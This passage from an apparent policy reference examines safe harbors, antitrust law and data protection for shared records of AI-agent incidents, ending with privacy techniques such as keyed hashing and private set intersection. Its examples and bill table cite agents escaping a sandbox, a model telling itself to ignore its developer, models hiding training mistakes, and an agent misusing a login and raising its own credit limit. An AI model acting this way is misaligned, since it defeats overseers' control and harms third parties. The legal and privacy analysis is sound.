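### Whether immunity protects careless firms

If reporting an incident shielded a company from the consequences of running agents carelessly, the company would have less reason to be careful. Supporters of safe harbors reply that the law can protect a company from liability for sharing a report while still holding it responsible for the harm the report describes.

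Suppose the retailer's agent has cost another supplier £100,000, and there is a 30% chance that this supplier will trace the loss to the retailer unaided. If the retailer stays silent, it can expect to pay £30,000. If it reports the incident and the supplier can use the report, it will pay the full £100,000, so reporting costs it an extra £70,000. Now suppose the law prevents the supplier from obtaining the report. The retailer can expect to pay £30,000 whether or not it reports, so it no longer has a reason to stay silent, and it still saves money by preventing the next incident. If the law instead removed liability for the harm itself, the retailer would pay nothing and would have no financial reason to take care.

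Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, people suing over an injury generally cannot obtain the analyses that American hospitals send to designated safety organisations, but the Act does not shield the patient's medical records. An equivalent rule for AI agents would protect the report a company shares but leave the original logs and traces available to courts, so a company could not hide a trace by attaching it to a report.

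The reply is less convincing from the victim's side. In the example, the supplier has a 70% chance of never learning who caused its loss, although the retailer and the exchange both know. SAFE's draft would require members to tell victims, and a legislature could make that a condition of the safe harbor. But telling the supplier exposes the retailer to the full £100,000, so the retailer would again save an expected £70,000 by staying silent. A safe harbor can make companies willing to tell each other about incidents, but legislators will probably need a legal duty, with a penalty for breaking it, to get companies to tell their victims.

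Immunity for sharing does protect firms that are careless in what they report about others. Under US credit law, a firm that negligently files a false report is not liable for defamation, so the person it named bears the loss. That may be tolerable in a learning record that does not name the companies involved. In a screening record, where a wrong entry can make someone lose business, Singapore's requirement of reasonable care seems better. Under that requirement, a supplier would keep its protection if it checked its logs and asked the retailer for the trace before filing, but not if it guessed.

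## Keeping shared records from becoming collusion

Even a careful and truthful entry can break competition law (antitrust law in the US), because many members of a shared record are rivals. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and the lamp supplier competes with other lamp suppliers. Under that law, rivals are supposed to set prices, choose customers and plan products separately, so regulators and courts are wary when these firms pool information.

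### Two ways a record can reduce competition

Sharing information can reduce the pressure to compete. Suppose two AI developers each charge $20 a month for a subscription. One plans to cut its price to $15 in January because its rival is about to launch a better model. In December, the rival reports in a shared record that the new model escaped from its sandbox during testing, so the launch will move from January to April. The first developer reads this and keeps its price at $20 for another three months. If it has a million subscribers, they pay $15 million more in total than they would have. The two companies never discussed prices. The account of the escape was useful for safety, but the launch date led the first developer to delay its price cut.

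The other danger is a joint refusal to deal, or boycott, in which firms agree not to do business with someone. Any lamp supplier can decide on its own to turn away the retailer's purchasing agent. But if all the suppliers agree to turn away every agent with an entry in the shared record, the retailer loses every supplier at once, including any that would have accepted the agent with a larger deposit. A boycott is more worrying when the members compete with the party they exclude. Established developers that controlled a record could keep a newcomer out of the market by listing its incidents more readily than their own.

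### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market, or produce or sell less are among those that are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way. If this doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

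Safety may not count as a benefit under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Members of a shared record would therefore do better to argue that the record helps each of them choose suppliers, customers and safeguards well, which benefits competition.

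Sharing incident records would probably be legal under antitrust law in most cases. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists it as a kind of cooperation unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and expects courts to uphold most such efforts under the rule of reason. The risk comes from other information that might be included with an incident report, such as future prices, release dates and customers' data. Even so, an antitrust lawsuit can harm a company that wins it. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

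### Cement buyers and Spanish borrowers

A century ago, the Supreme Court considered a record of customers' misconduct. American cement manufacturers used to promise a building contractor all the cement for a particular job at a fixed price, but the contractor could buy elsewhere if the market price fell. Some contractors signed such contracts with several manufacturers for the same job. When the market price rose, these contractors bought cement at the fixed price from every manufacturer, far more than the job needed, while each manufacturer saw only one ordinary order.

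The 19-member manufacturers' association collected these contracts and checked how much cement each job required. According to Quimbee's summary of *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the association also circulated lists of contractors who were late in paying. The Supreme Court held in that case that rivals could lawfully gather and share information to stop buyers from obtaining cement by fraud. It also accepted the lists of late payers because there was no evidence that the members had agreed on how to treat anyone named in them, and each manufacturer decided for itself whether to give credit.

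Courts still reason this way. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), a bankrupt retailer's trustee sued finance companies that had shared information about the retailer's credit while it was struggling. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the trustee had not plausibly alleged that the companies had agreed to refuse the retailer credit.

The cement decision is a weaker precedent for sharing prices. The Court also allowed the cement manufacturers to exchange the prices of completed sales, but in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) it condemned an exchange of recent prices among makers of cardboard boxes. It distinguished the cement case because those sellers were protecting themselves from fraud. That reasoning fits a supplier that warns others about an agent using stolen logins. Nobody has defrauded developers who compare accidents in their own laboratories,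 so the reasoning fits them less well, and they would have to rely on the general rule of reason.

The European Union's leading case concerned a credit register. Spanish banks wanted to see what a loan applicant already owed and whether the applicant had defaulted, and Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the plan. In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if it meets three conditions:

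- The market is not highly concentrated.
- The register does not reveal which lenders the information came from.
- All lenders can get access to it and use it on equal terms.

A register can even increase competition. A bank knows how its own borrowers repay, but its rivals have to guess, so they may hesitate to offer those borrowers a better deal. *Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* (2007), a commentary on the case, says that lenders can make better offers when they understand each customer's risk. Some borrowers will lose, because banks that see their histories will charge them more or turn them down. CDBF, a banking law centre in Geneva, explains that where an agreement must be justified by its benefits, the Court looks at the effect on consumers as a whole, not on each one.

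A record open to thousands of deployers and the businesses that deal with their agents could meet all three conditions. The operator would know who had filed an entry but would leave the name out of search results. A record limited to the largest developers would have more trouble meeting the conditions. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and an entry's technical details could easily reveal which of them had filed it. Such a record would not automatically be illegal in Europe, but its members could not rely on *Asnef-Equifax* and would need to examine the record's effects on competition.

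### When exclusion becomes a boycott

The leading American case on expulsion from a joint body is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops ran a cooperative that bought goods at wholesale. It expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific argued that the expulsion was a boycott and illegal *per se*.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that expulsion from a cooperative is illegal *per se* only if the cooperative has market power or controls something firms need to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

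By this test, a small new exchange could probably turn down a developer without much legal risk. That would change if cloud companies, payment networks and large customers began to accept agents only from the exchange's members, because a developer that could not join might then be unable to sell its models. An exchange's operator should settle fair admission rules early, because the legal risk of excluding a company grows as the exchange becomes more useful.

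Members can also collude by boycotting outsiders, and an outsider's bad conduct is a poor defence. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if copying were unlawful. Companies can tell each other about agents' misbehavior, as the cement manufacturers did about customers who had not paid, much more safely than they can agree on a punishment, as the designers did.

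### Caution about copied models

Distillation attacks, in which competitors copy AI developers' models, already pose a problem that closely resembles the cement manufacturers'. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Developers would have a better chance of spotting the pattern if they compared accounts.

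They have done so only cautiously. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, lists information that could help, including account details, the networks that requests come from, and prompts in scrambled form. None of these reveals a price or a product plan, and false accounts resemble the buyers' fraud in the cement case, so the members are probably more cautious than the law requires.

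According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let researchers simply call their counterparts at a rival, and busy researchers would rather not spend time on a full legal review. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that concern about antitrust law may also be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited a joint testing exercise in 2025 to each other's public models. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the damage is invisible because it consists of collaborations that firms drop before they start.

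That also makes the claim hard to check. Much of the evidence comes from developers, which would benefit from looser rules, and from lawyers who propose them. Just Security's article, for example, comes from people who drafted a predecessor of the bill it supports. The article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help a competitor or admit a failure can blame antitrust law.

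Some responses to copying would be legally risky even under clear rules. Suppose several developers agreed to offer each new model only to trusted customers for its first three months. The agreement would delay access for copiers and for every other customer outside the trusted group, and a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output.

### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

From 2000 to 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies would normally presume a collaboration lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. Felstead (2025) doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers, which are too large and too few.

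The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who was chair by March 2026, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. ProMarket reports that the agencies asked specifically about new technologies and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, was among those that welcomed the inquiry, and several respondents asked for guidance on AI safety. There is no public sign that the agencies had issued any by early December.

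Guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uneasy, and the next year Congress included the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

Without waiting for new guidelines, the operator of a shared record can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. The delay is a serious problem for two researchers with an urgent question, but less so for a permanent exchange, which could ask once about its standing rules.

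Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, competitors that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research venture face actual damages instead of triple damages, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. The act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, so a learning record with a written membership agreement might qualify, though nobody appears to have tested this. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output.

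### What the July 2026 bill would allow

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a more specific remedy, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The bill would create two antitrust exemptions for companies and other non-federal bodies. One covers exchanging information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and the other covers agreements to delay or limit AI to reduce such a risk.

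A covered risk is the *potential* for an AI system to do one of six things:

- A hostile country, or an entity that it owns, controls or directs, steals, copies or weaponises the system in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- The system substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- It disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
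- It substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control, contain or shut it down, including by deceptive or unauthorised activity.
- It improves AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- It is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

Companies that share information must do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill allows an insubstantial part of their activity to serve other purposes. Recipients must use the information only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. Companies sharing a screening record could therefore warn each other about an agent but could not agree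 to boycott it.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued has to prove that it met the conditions, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. This gives companies a reason to record why they are sharing something when they share it.

Whether an ordinary AI agent's misbehavior counts depends mostly on the clause about losing control. The table applies the bill's definitions to events described earlier in this reference.

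| Event | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave their sandbox and enter Hugging Face's systems | Very likely | They defeated OpenAI's containment |
| A model writes itself instructions to ignore the developer's messages | Very likely | The developer may lose control of it |
| Models conceal mistakes during training | Arguable | This makes evaluation harder, but perhaps not "substantially" |
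| A foreign laboratory uses false accounts to copy a model | Probably, if the laboratory is Chinese | The developer may have to prove that the Chinese state owns, controls or directs the laboratory |
| The retailer's purchasing agent uses a salesperson's login | Probably not | The retailer could still stop the agent, and the supplier has no authority over it |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's database | Probably not | It does harm, but its operator keeps control |

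A lawyer might argue that the word "potential" stretches the definition to cover a model that would use somebody else's login, since such a model could also get around its operator's controls. But the company relying on that argument would have to prove it, and it often does not know what caused the incident when it first files an entry.

The bill therefore clearly protects sharing records of the most alarming incidents but gives little protection for sharing records of common ones. Sharing the common ones is probably still legal under the rule of reason. However, cautious lawyers might treat anything outside the exemption as unsafe, and companies could then share less about ordinary failures than they would have without the bill. Congress could prevent this by adding that the exemption has no bearing on whether other conduct is legal.

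The rules for coordinated delay are different. Companies must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. The notice stays secret, so customers might never know why a product was late. The department can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove their defense, or if the department shows that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. The bill's list of excluded conduct, including price fixing and boycotts, applies only to the sharing exemption, although the exclusive-purpose requirement would rule out much of the same behavior.

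### Who opposes an exemption

Most of the opposition concerns joint slowdowns. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the established companies want protection from newer rivals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they favour structured safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley said at a September hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption for companies so powerful.

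One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to many past cases of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most of the experts rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. However, they were answering a question about coordinating the release of new capabilities, so we can't infer from their answers what they think of sharing incident reports.

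Supporters of the bill have tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations. In mid-November, the experts in the Chamber's survey were still debating whether Congress should create one.

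An exemption limited to incident reports would address much of this criticism, because it would give established companies little power over newcomers as long as newcomers could take part in the shared record. The present bill combines sharing with coordinated delay, which makes sharing depend on the more controversial proposal.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). No ruling has been reported.

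Most of the alleged agreement took place in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of the other three companies endorsed the proposals the same day. Amodei had suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

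The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that rivals acted alike has not been enough. The companies can argue that four executives expressed similar opinions and committed to nothing. The plaintiffs can answer that public promises between competitors are still promises, and that Altman spoke of starting work. If a court finds an agreement to slow down, the companies will have serious difficulty defending it, because agreements between competitors to restrict output are normally illegal *per se*.

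Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why the features that make a joint pause effective also increase its antitrust risk. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, but its rivals can overtake it. For a joint pause to hold, the companies need commitments, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement. Hiring a common auditor to trigger the pauses helps only somewhat, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a statute required the pause, the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

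A shared record could also lead to collusion. Suppose a developer reports that its agents escaped through a badly configured network connection. Its rivals check their own connections, and one of them decides to postpone a launch. Each has used the information independently. But if the record's rules require every member to suspend similar models until the investigation ends, those rules amount to an agreement to pause. Even without such a rule, if members met about an incident and several then postponed launches, a plaintiff's lawyer would take an interest and could ask the court for the members' messages.

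### Working rules for a shared record

**Entries should leave out prices, product plans and release dates.** A developer can report that an "unreleased model" escaped from a test without giving the model's name or launch date. The joint entry on the purchasing agent gives the retailer's credit limit as £50,000, a figure that should be removed before other suppliers read it because credit terms are part of the price. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court held that beer wholesalers had fixed prices when they agreed to stop giving shops free credit. The entry can still record that the agent raised its own limit without permission and opened a page of other retailers' prices, but it must not repeat those prices. Members should send entries to their security staff and keep them from sales and pricing teams.

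**Each member should decide for itself what to do about an entry.** The operator can report that an agent misused a login and publish technical advice on preventing this, but it should not tell members to refuse the agent. If the operator supplies a screening tool that by default blocks every agent with an open entry, and nobody changes the setting, the result will look much like a boycott. It would be safer to require each member to choose its own threshold when it installs the tool and to record its reasons.

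**Membership should be open to any firm that meets published, relevant conditions**, such as protecting the data and contributing its own reports. Fees should be low enough for small developers to afford. If the operator turns down a firm, it should give reasons and allow an appeal. American law may not require these steps of a small exchange, but they take little effort and are evidence that the members are not using the record against their rivals.

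**Statistics should be old enough and broad enough to hide individual firms.** The US Justice Department and the FTC once set conditions for hospital surveys of prices and wages. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five hospitals had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this policy in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer offers legal protection, but an operator could still use them as a starting point. If a total covered only three large developers and one had published its incident count, another could subtract that count and its own to work out the third's.

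Three months is too long to wait for a warning about an ongoing attack. The operator can send the technical warning at once and hold back commercial details, such as how many customers a developer lost or which product it postponed.

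## Protecting people whose data is in the records

Removing prices and launch dates from an entry protects competition, but the trace behind the entry still contains information about people. These include the lamp supplier's salesperson and people who wrote to the retailer's buying team without knowing that an AI agent could read the mailbox.

### Why a trace reveals more than a bank entry

A fraud database typically holds a person's name, address and date of birth, and a short statement of what the person allegedly did. A trace can hold anything the agent read or wrote. Suppose the purchasing agent opened 200 emails that night while looking for order confirmations. One might be from a driver who missed a delivery because of a hospital appointment, and another might be a job application. The trace can also include guesses from the agent's reasoning, for instance that the driver is seriously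 ill and the supplier will be short of staff.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists browsers, coding environments and bank accounts among the tools an agent may use, so a record of its activity could include a user's browsing history, private files and payments. It could also include the user's prompts, and people write things in prompts that they would not put on a loan application.

A bank that files a fraud entry knows whom the entry is about, but the retailer may have no list of the people in its agent's trace. Most of those people have never used the agent, so the retailer cannot easily warn them if the trace leaks.

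### What has gone wrong with financial pools

A large store of personal data attracts thieves. In 2017, attackers stole the details of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, including Social Security numbers for nearly all of them. The US government had warned companies in March about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package for building websites. Equifax told its staff to install the fix, but nobody installed it on the website where people disputed errors in their credit reports, and a scan failed to detect the flaw there.

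The attackers entered through that website in May. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that opened 48 more databases, and they went unnoticed for 76 days. Equifax's equipment for inspecting network traffic let encrypted traffic through uninspected because a security certificate had expired months earlier. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states.

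A store of agent traces would be more useful to steal in one respect, because agents log in to other systems for much of their work and their traces are full of passwords and access keys. A thief could use these to break into the members' own systems, much as Equifax's attackers used the passwords they found to get into other systems. SAFE's draft tells members to preserve the credentials an agent used, but members should keep them in their own secure storage and never send them to the exchange.

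Companies also find new uses for data they already hold. When someone applied for a mortgage, the US credit bureaus used to sell that fact to competing lenders, who then called the applicant repeatedly. Congress passed a law in 2025 that restricts the sale of these "trigger leads" from March 2026. Members of an exchange for agent incidents would be similarly tempted. A developer could train its next model on other companies' traces, or its sales staff could search them for a rival's unhappy customers.

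### Permissible purposes in US credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a credit bureau release a report only for a "permissible purpose". These purposes include decisions about credit, insurance or a job, the review of an existing account, and other legitimate business needs in a transaction the person started. An employer must first get the person's written permission. Ordinary marketing is not a permissible purpose, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped TransUnion from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. Lenders may still buy lists of people to whom they will make a firm offer of credit, but the lists must exclude anyone who has opted out.

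The rule depends on the bureau checking who its customers are. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The FTC said the records covered more than 163,000 people and that ChoicePoint had ignored obvious warning signs in the criminals' applications. An exchange for agent records would have to check its members as carefully as a bureau should, because a criminal would learn a lot from a list of agents that misuse passwords.

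The Act protects individuals, so it would not normally cover an entry about the retailer's agent. That could change if the entry named the buyer who told the agent to get the order through. If employers then used the exchange to check job applicants, the exchange could count as a credit bureau under US law and have all of a bureau's duties.

### European limits on purpose, scoring and retention

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to handle personal data. A private exchange would probably rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to show that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. It would also have to state its purposes, use the data only in ways compatible with them, and delete the data when it no longer needs it.

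The GDPR also generally requires a company that gets someone's data from a third party to tell that person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. An exchange that accepted the 200 emails would have to consider whether to contact everyone who wrote them, so it would be much simpler to refuse the emails.

On 7 December 2023, the European Court of Justice limited two practices of SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. One was keeping insolvency data for too long. Germany's public insolvency register shows for six months that a court has released someone from their remaining debts, but credit bureaus' code of conduct let them keep this information for three years. According to the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), private bureaus may not keep it longer than the public register does, because the release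 is meant to let people return to economic life. JD Supra's *CJEU considers approach to retention* explains that SCHUFA could not justify the longer period by its legitimate interests.

So an industry cannot settle the retention period just by writing it into a code of conduct. The ruling is less useful for choosing the right period for agents, because the Court took the six months from a German legislative decision, and no legislature has made such a decision about agent incidents.

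The other practice was SCHUFA's scoring of how likely a person is to repay, which banks use to decide on loans. The Court held that if the score plays a determining role in the banks' decisions, producing it is itself an automated decision. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, though national law can allow exceptions. Before this ruling, a bureau could argue that only the bank made a decision. An exchange that turned entries into risk scores could likewise be responsible for what its members do with them, at least where a score decides whether an individual, such as a freelancer who runs an agent, gets work. The rule usually wouldn't cover a score for a large company's agent.

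### Article 75 and sharing among banks

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 adds rules for groups of firms that share information about customers. Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, points out that it supplements the GDPR and does not replace it. Article 75, which applies from 10 July 2027, permits sharing only where it is "strictly necessary" for the firms' anti-money-laundering duties. The text on EUR-Lex sets these conditions, among others:

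- The customer is associated with a higher risk, or the firm needs more information to find out whether this is so.
- The partnership has assessed the effect on data protection, and supervisors have checked its safeguards, before it starts.
- Each firm records every exchange and makes its own assessment before refusing or dropping a customer.
- Members share what an AI system has produced only if people have adequately overseen the process.
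- Members do not pass the information on, apart from a few exceptions such as reports to the authorities.

The regulation also bans commercial use of the data. Firms must keep their records for five years after the customer relationship ends and then delete the personal data, though authorities can extend this period in particular cases. Firms may not redact these records, so a bank has to limit what it includes when it shares them, while its own complete file stays available to investigators. Keeping the full record but limiting what is shared would also suit agent traces.

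Banks do not yet know exactly how supervisors will read Article 75. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is preparing guidelines with the European Data Protection Board (AMLA, 2026). They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, so the final version may well be published after the article takes effect.

### The rise and retreat of Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

The article had already ended one project, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded it in July 2020 to look for money laundering across all five banks. Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes a plan in which the banks would send encrypted data to TMNL, which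 would combine the data, search for unusual patterns and send alerts back to the banks involved.

TMNL told PrivacyWeb, for *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*, that it replaced identities with codes and was monitoring only companies for the time being. Writing from inside TMNL, Siegers (2024) defended pooling data in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, but there seems to be no public count of the launderers TMNL caught. i-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* called TMNL "tight-lipped" about its early results.

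A Dutch bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all their customers, except payments under €100 by private individuals, according to a government comparison, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*. IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022) reported that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called this a "banking dragnet". The authority also argued that storing the data interferes with people's rights, even if nobody looks at it.

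The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, was also unconvinced. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Privacy First, the Council found that the government had not shown that joint monitoring was necessary and proportionate, and warned of exclusion and discrimination. The government still wanted to proceed.

The EU then settled on narrower rules. In February 2024 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad revealed that TMNL did not fit them, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. In July the banks decided to wind down TMNL's operations and look for a model that would comply (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

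TMNL existed to find networks that nobody suspected, which requires first combining the payments of many innocent customers. Article 75 conflicted with this purpose because it lets firms share data only about customers they already have some reason to examine. In other ways, Article 75 is broader than the Dutch bill, since firms from different sectors and public authorities can join, and they can share suspicions as well as transactions.

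Dutch authorities have since turned to smaller exchanges. The Ministry of Finance's *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak* (2025) describes a European pilot in which banks and the government units that receive suspicious-transaction reports share information about specific cases under existing law. The ministry expected the first results in 2026.

Developers who pooled all their customers' traces to search for rogue agents would face the same objections as TMNL. The case for sharing evidence about an incident that one developer has already found would be much stronger.

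### Redaction

The simplest protection is to delete or replace the sensitive parts of a trace before sharing it. Redaction needs no special technology, but somebody has to decide what to remove, and investigators lose whatever that person cuts.

Removing names also fails when the remaining text identifies someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches for local services and for people who shared her surname. Prompts tend to be longer and more personal than searches.

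Software can do much of the redaction but will miss some names. If it catches 99% of mentions, it will miss about six in a trace that mentions people 600 times, and the chance that it catches all 600 is only about 0.2%.

### Keyed hashing

A hash function turns text into a string of fixed length that nobody can convert back. The same text always produces the same string, so two suppliers could compare strings to find out whether an agent had used the same login on both their systems.

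Plain hashing does not protect data that can be guessed. There are fewer than a billion possible Social Security numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second to find the match. A *keyed* hash mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can test guesses.

Keyed hashing takes very little computing time. But if 120 members share one key, a dishonest employee at any of them can use it to test guesses about everybody's entries. Members also have to write logins in the same format, because "j.martin" and "J Martin" produce unrelated hashes.

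Hashed data may still count as personal data. The European Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data can be personal for a company that can link them to people, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. An exchange could therefore have fewer duties if it never holds the key that links the codes to people.

### Private set intersection

With private set intersection, two companies learn which entries they have in common and nothing about the others, apart from roughly how many there are. One version works like this:

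1. Each company turns its entries into numbers and chooses a secret number.
2. It scrambles each entry by raising it to the power of its secret number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. It sends the results to the other company.
3. The other company scrambles them again with its own secret number and returns them in the same order.
4. Entries that were the same at the start are still the same after both scramblings, whichever came first.

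In a toy example, the prime is 23, the entry is 5, and the two companies' secret numbers are 3 and 5. The first company calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The second company then calculates 10⁵ = 100,000, which leaves 19. If the second company goes first, it calculates 5⁵ = 3,125, which leaves 20, and the first company then calculates 20³ = 8,000, which also leaves 19. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly recover the entry.

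Hugging Face could have used this method to compare the server name it found with OpenAI's list of servers. But it did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it would have had to ask every developer. If 120 members all compared lists with one another, they would need 7,140 comparisons, each requiring two companies to run compatible software. A go-between could reduce this work.

The method does not stop a company from lying about its list. A lamp supplier could enter the names of 10,000 shops and learn which of them have had trouble with a rival supplier. The operator can limit the length of lists and audit whether members have evidence for their entries. A match reveals only that both companies know something, so they still have to decide how much of the evidence to share.

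### Pooled statistics

Sometimes members need only a total. Suppose an exchange wants to know how many of 200 deployers had an agent use somebody else's login last month. Each deployer tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the deployer tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes is an admission or the result of a coin toss.

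If the true share of deployers with an incident is *r*, the expected share of yes answers is *r*/2 + 1/4. If 30% say yes, the best estimate of *r* is 10%. With only 200 deployers this estimate is poor, because the noise creates a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With 20,000 deployers the margin would shrink to 1.3 points. The protection weakens if the exchange repeats the same question about the same month, because the coin tosses average out.

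Statistics also cannot tell the lamp supplier which agent to look out for, or tell an investigator why an agent used the login.

### Project Aurora's test on invented payments

*Project Aurora*, run by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested how well banks could find money launderers while keeping bank data protected. The test used artificial payment data, so the project team knew who the launderers were.

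The project first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Encrypting everything this way was unworkable because the encrypted data were too large, even for machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The team then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. It also tried federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model.

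| Arrangement | Launderers detected | Fall in false alarms compared with ordinary rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | – |
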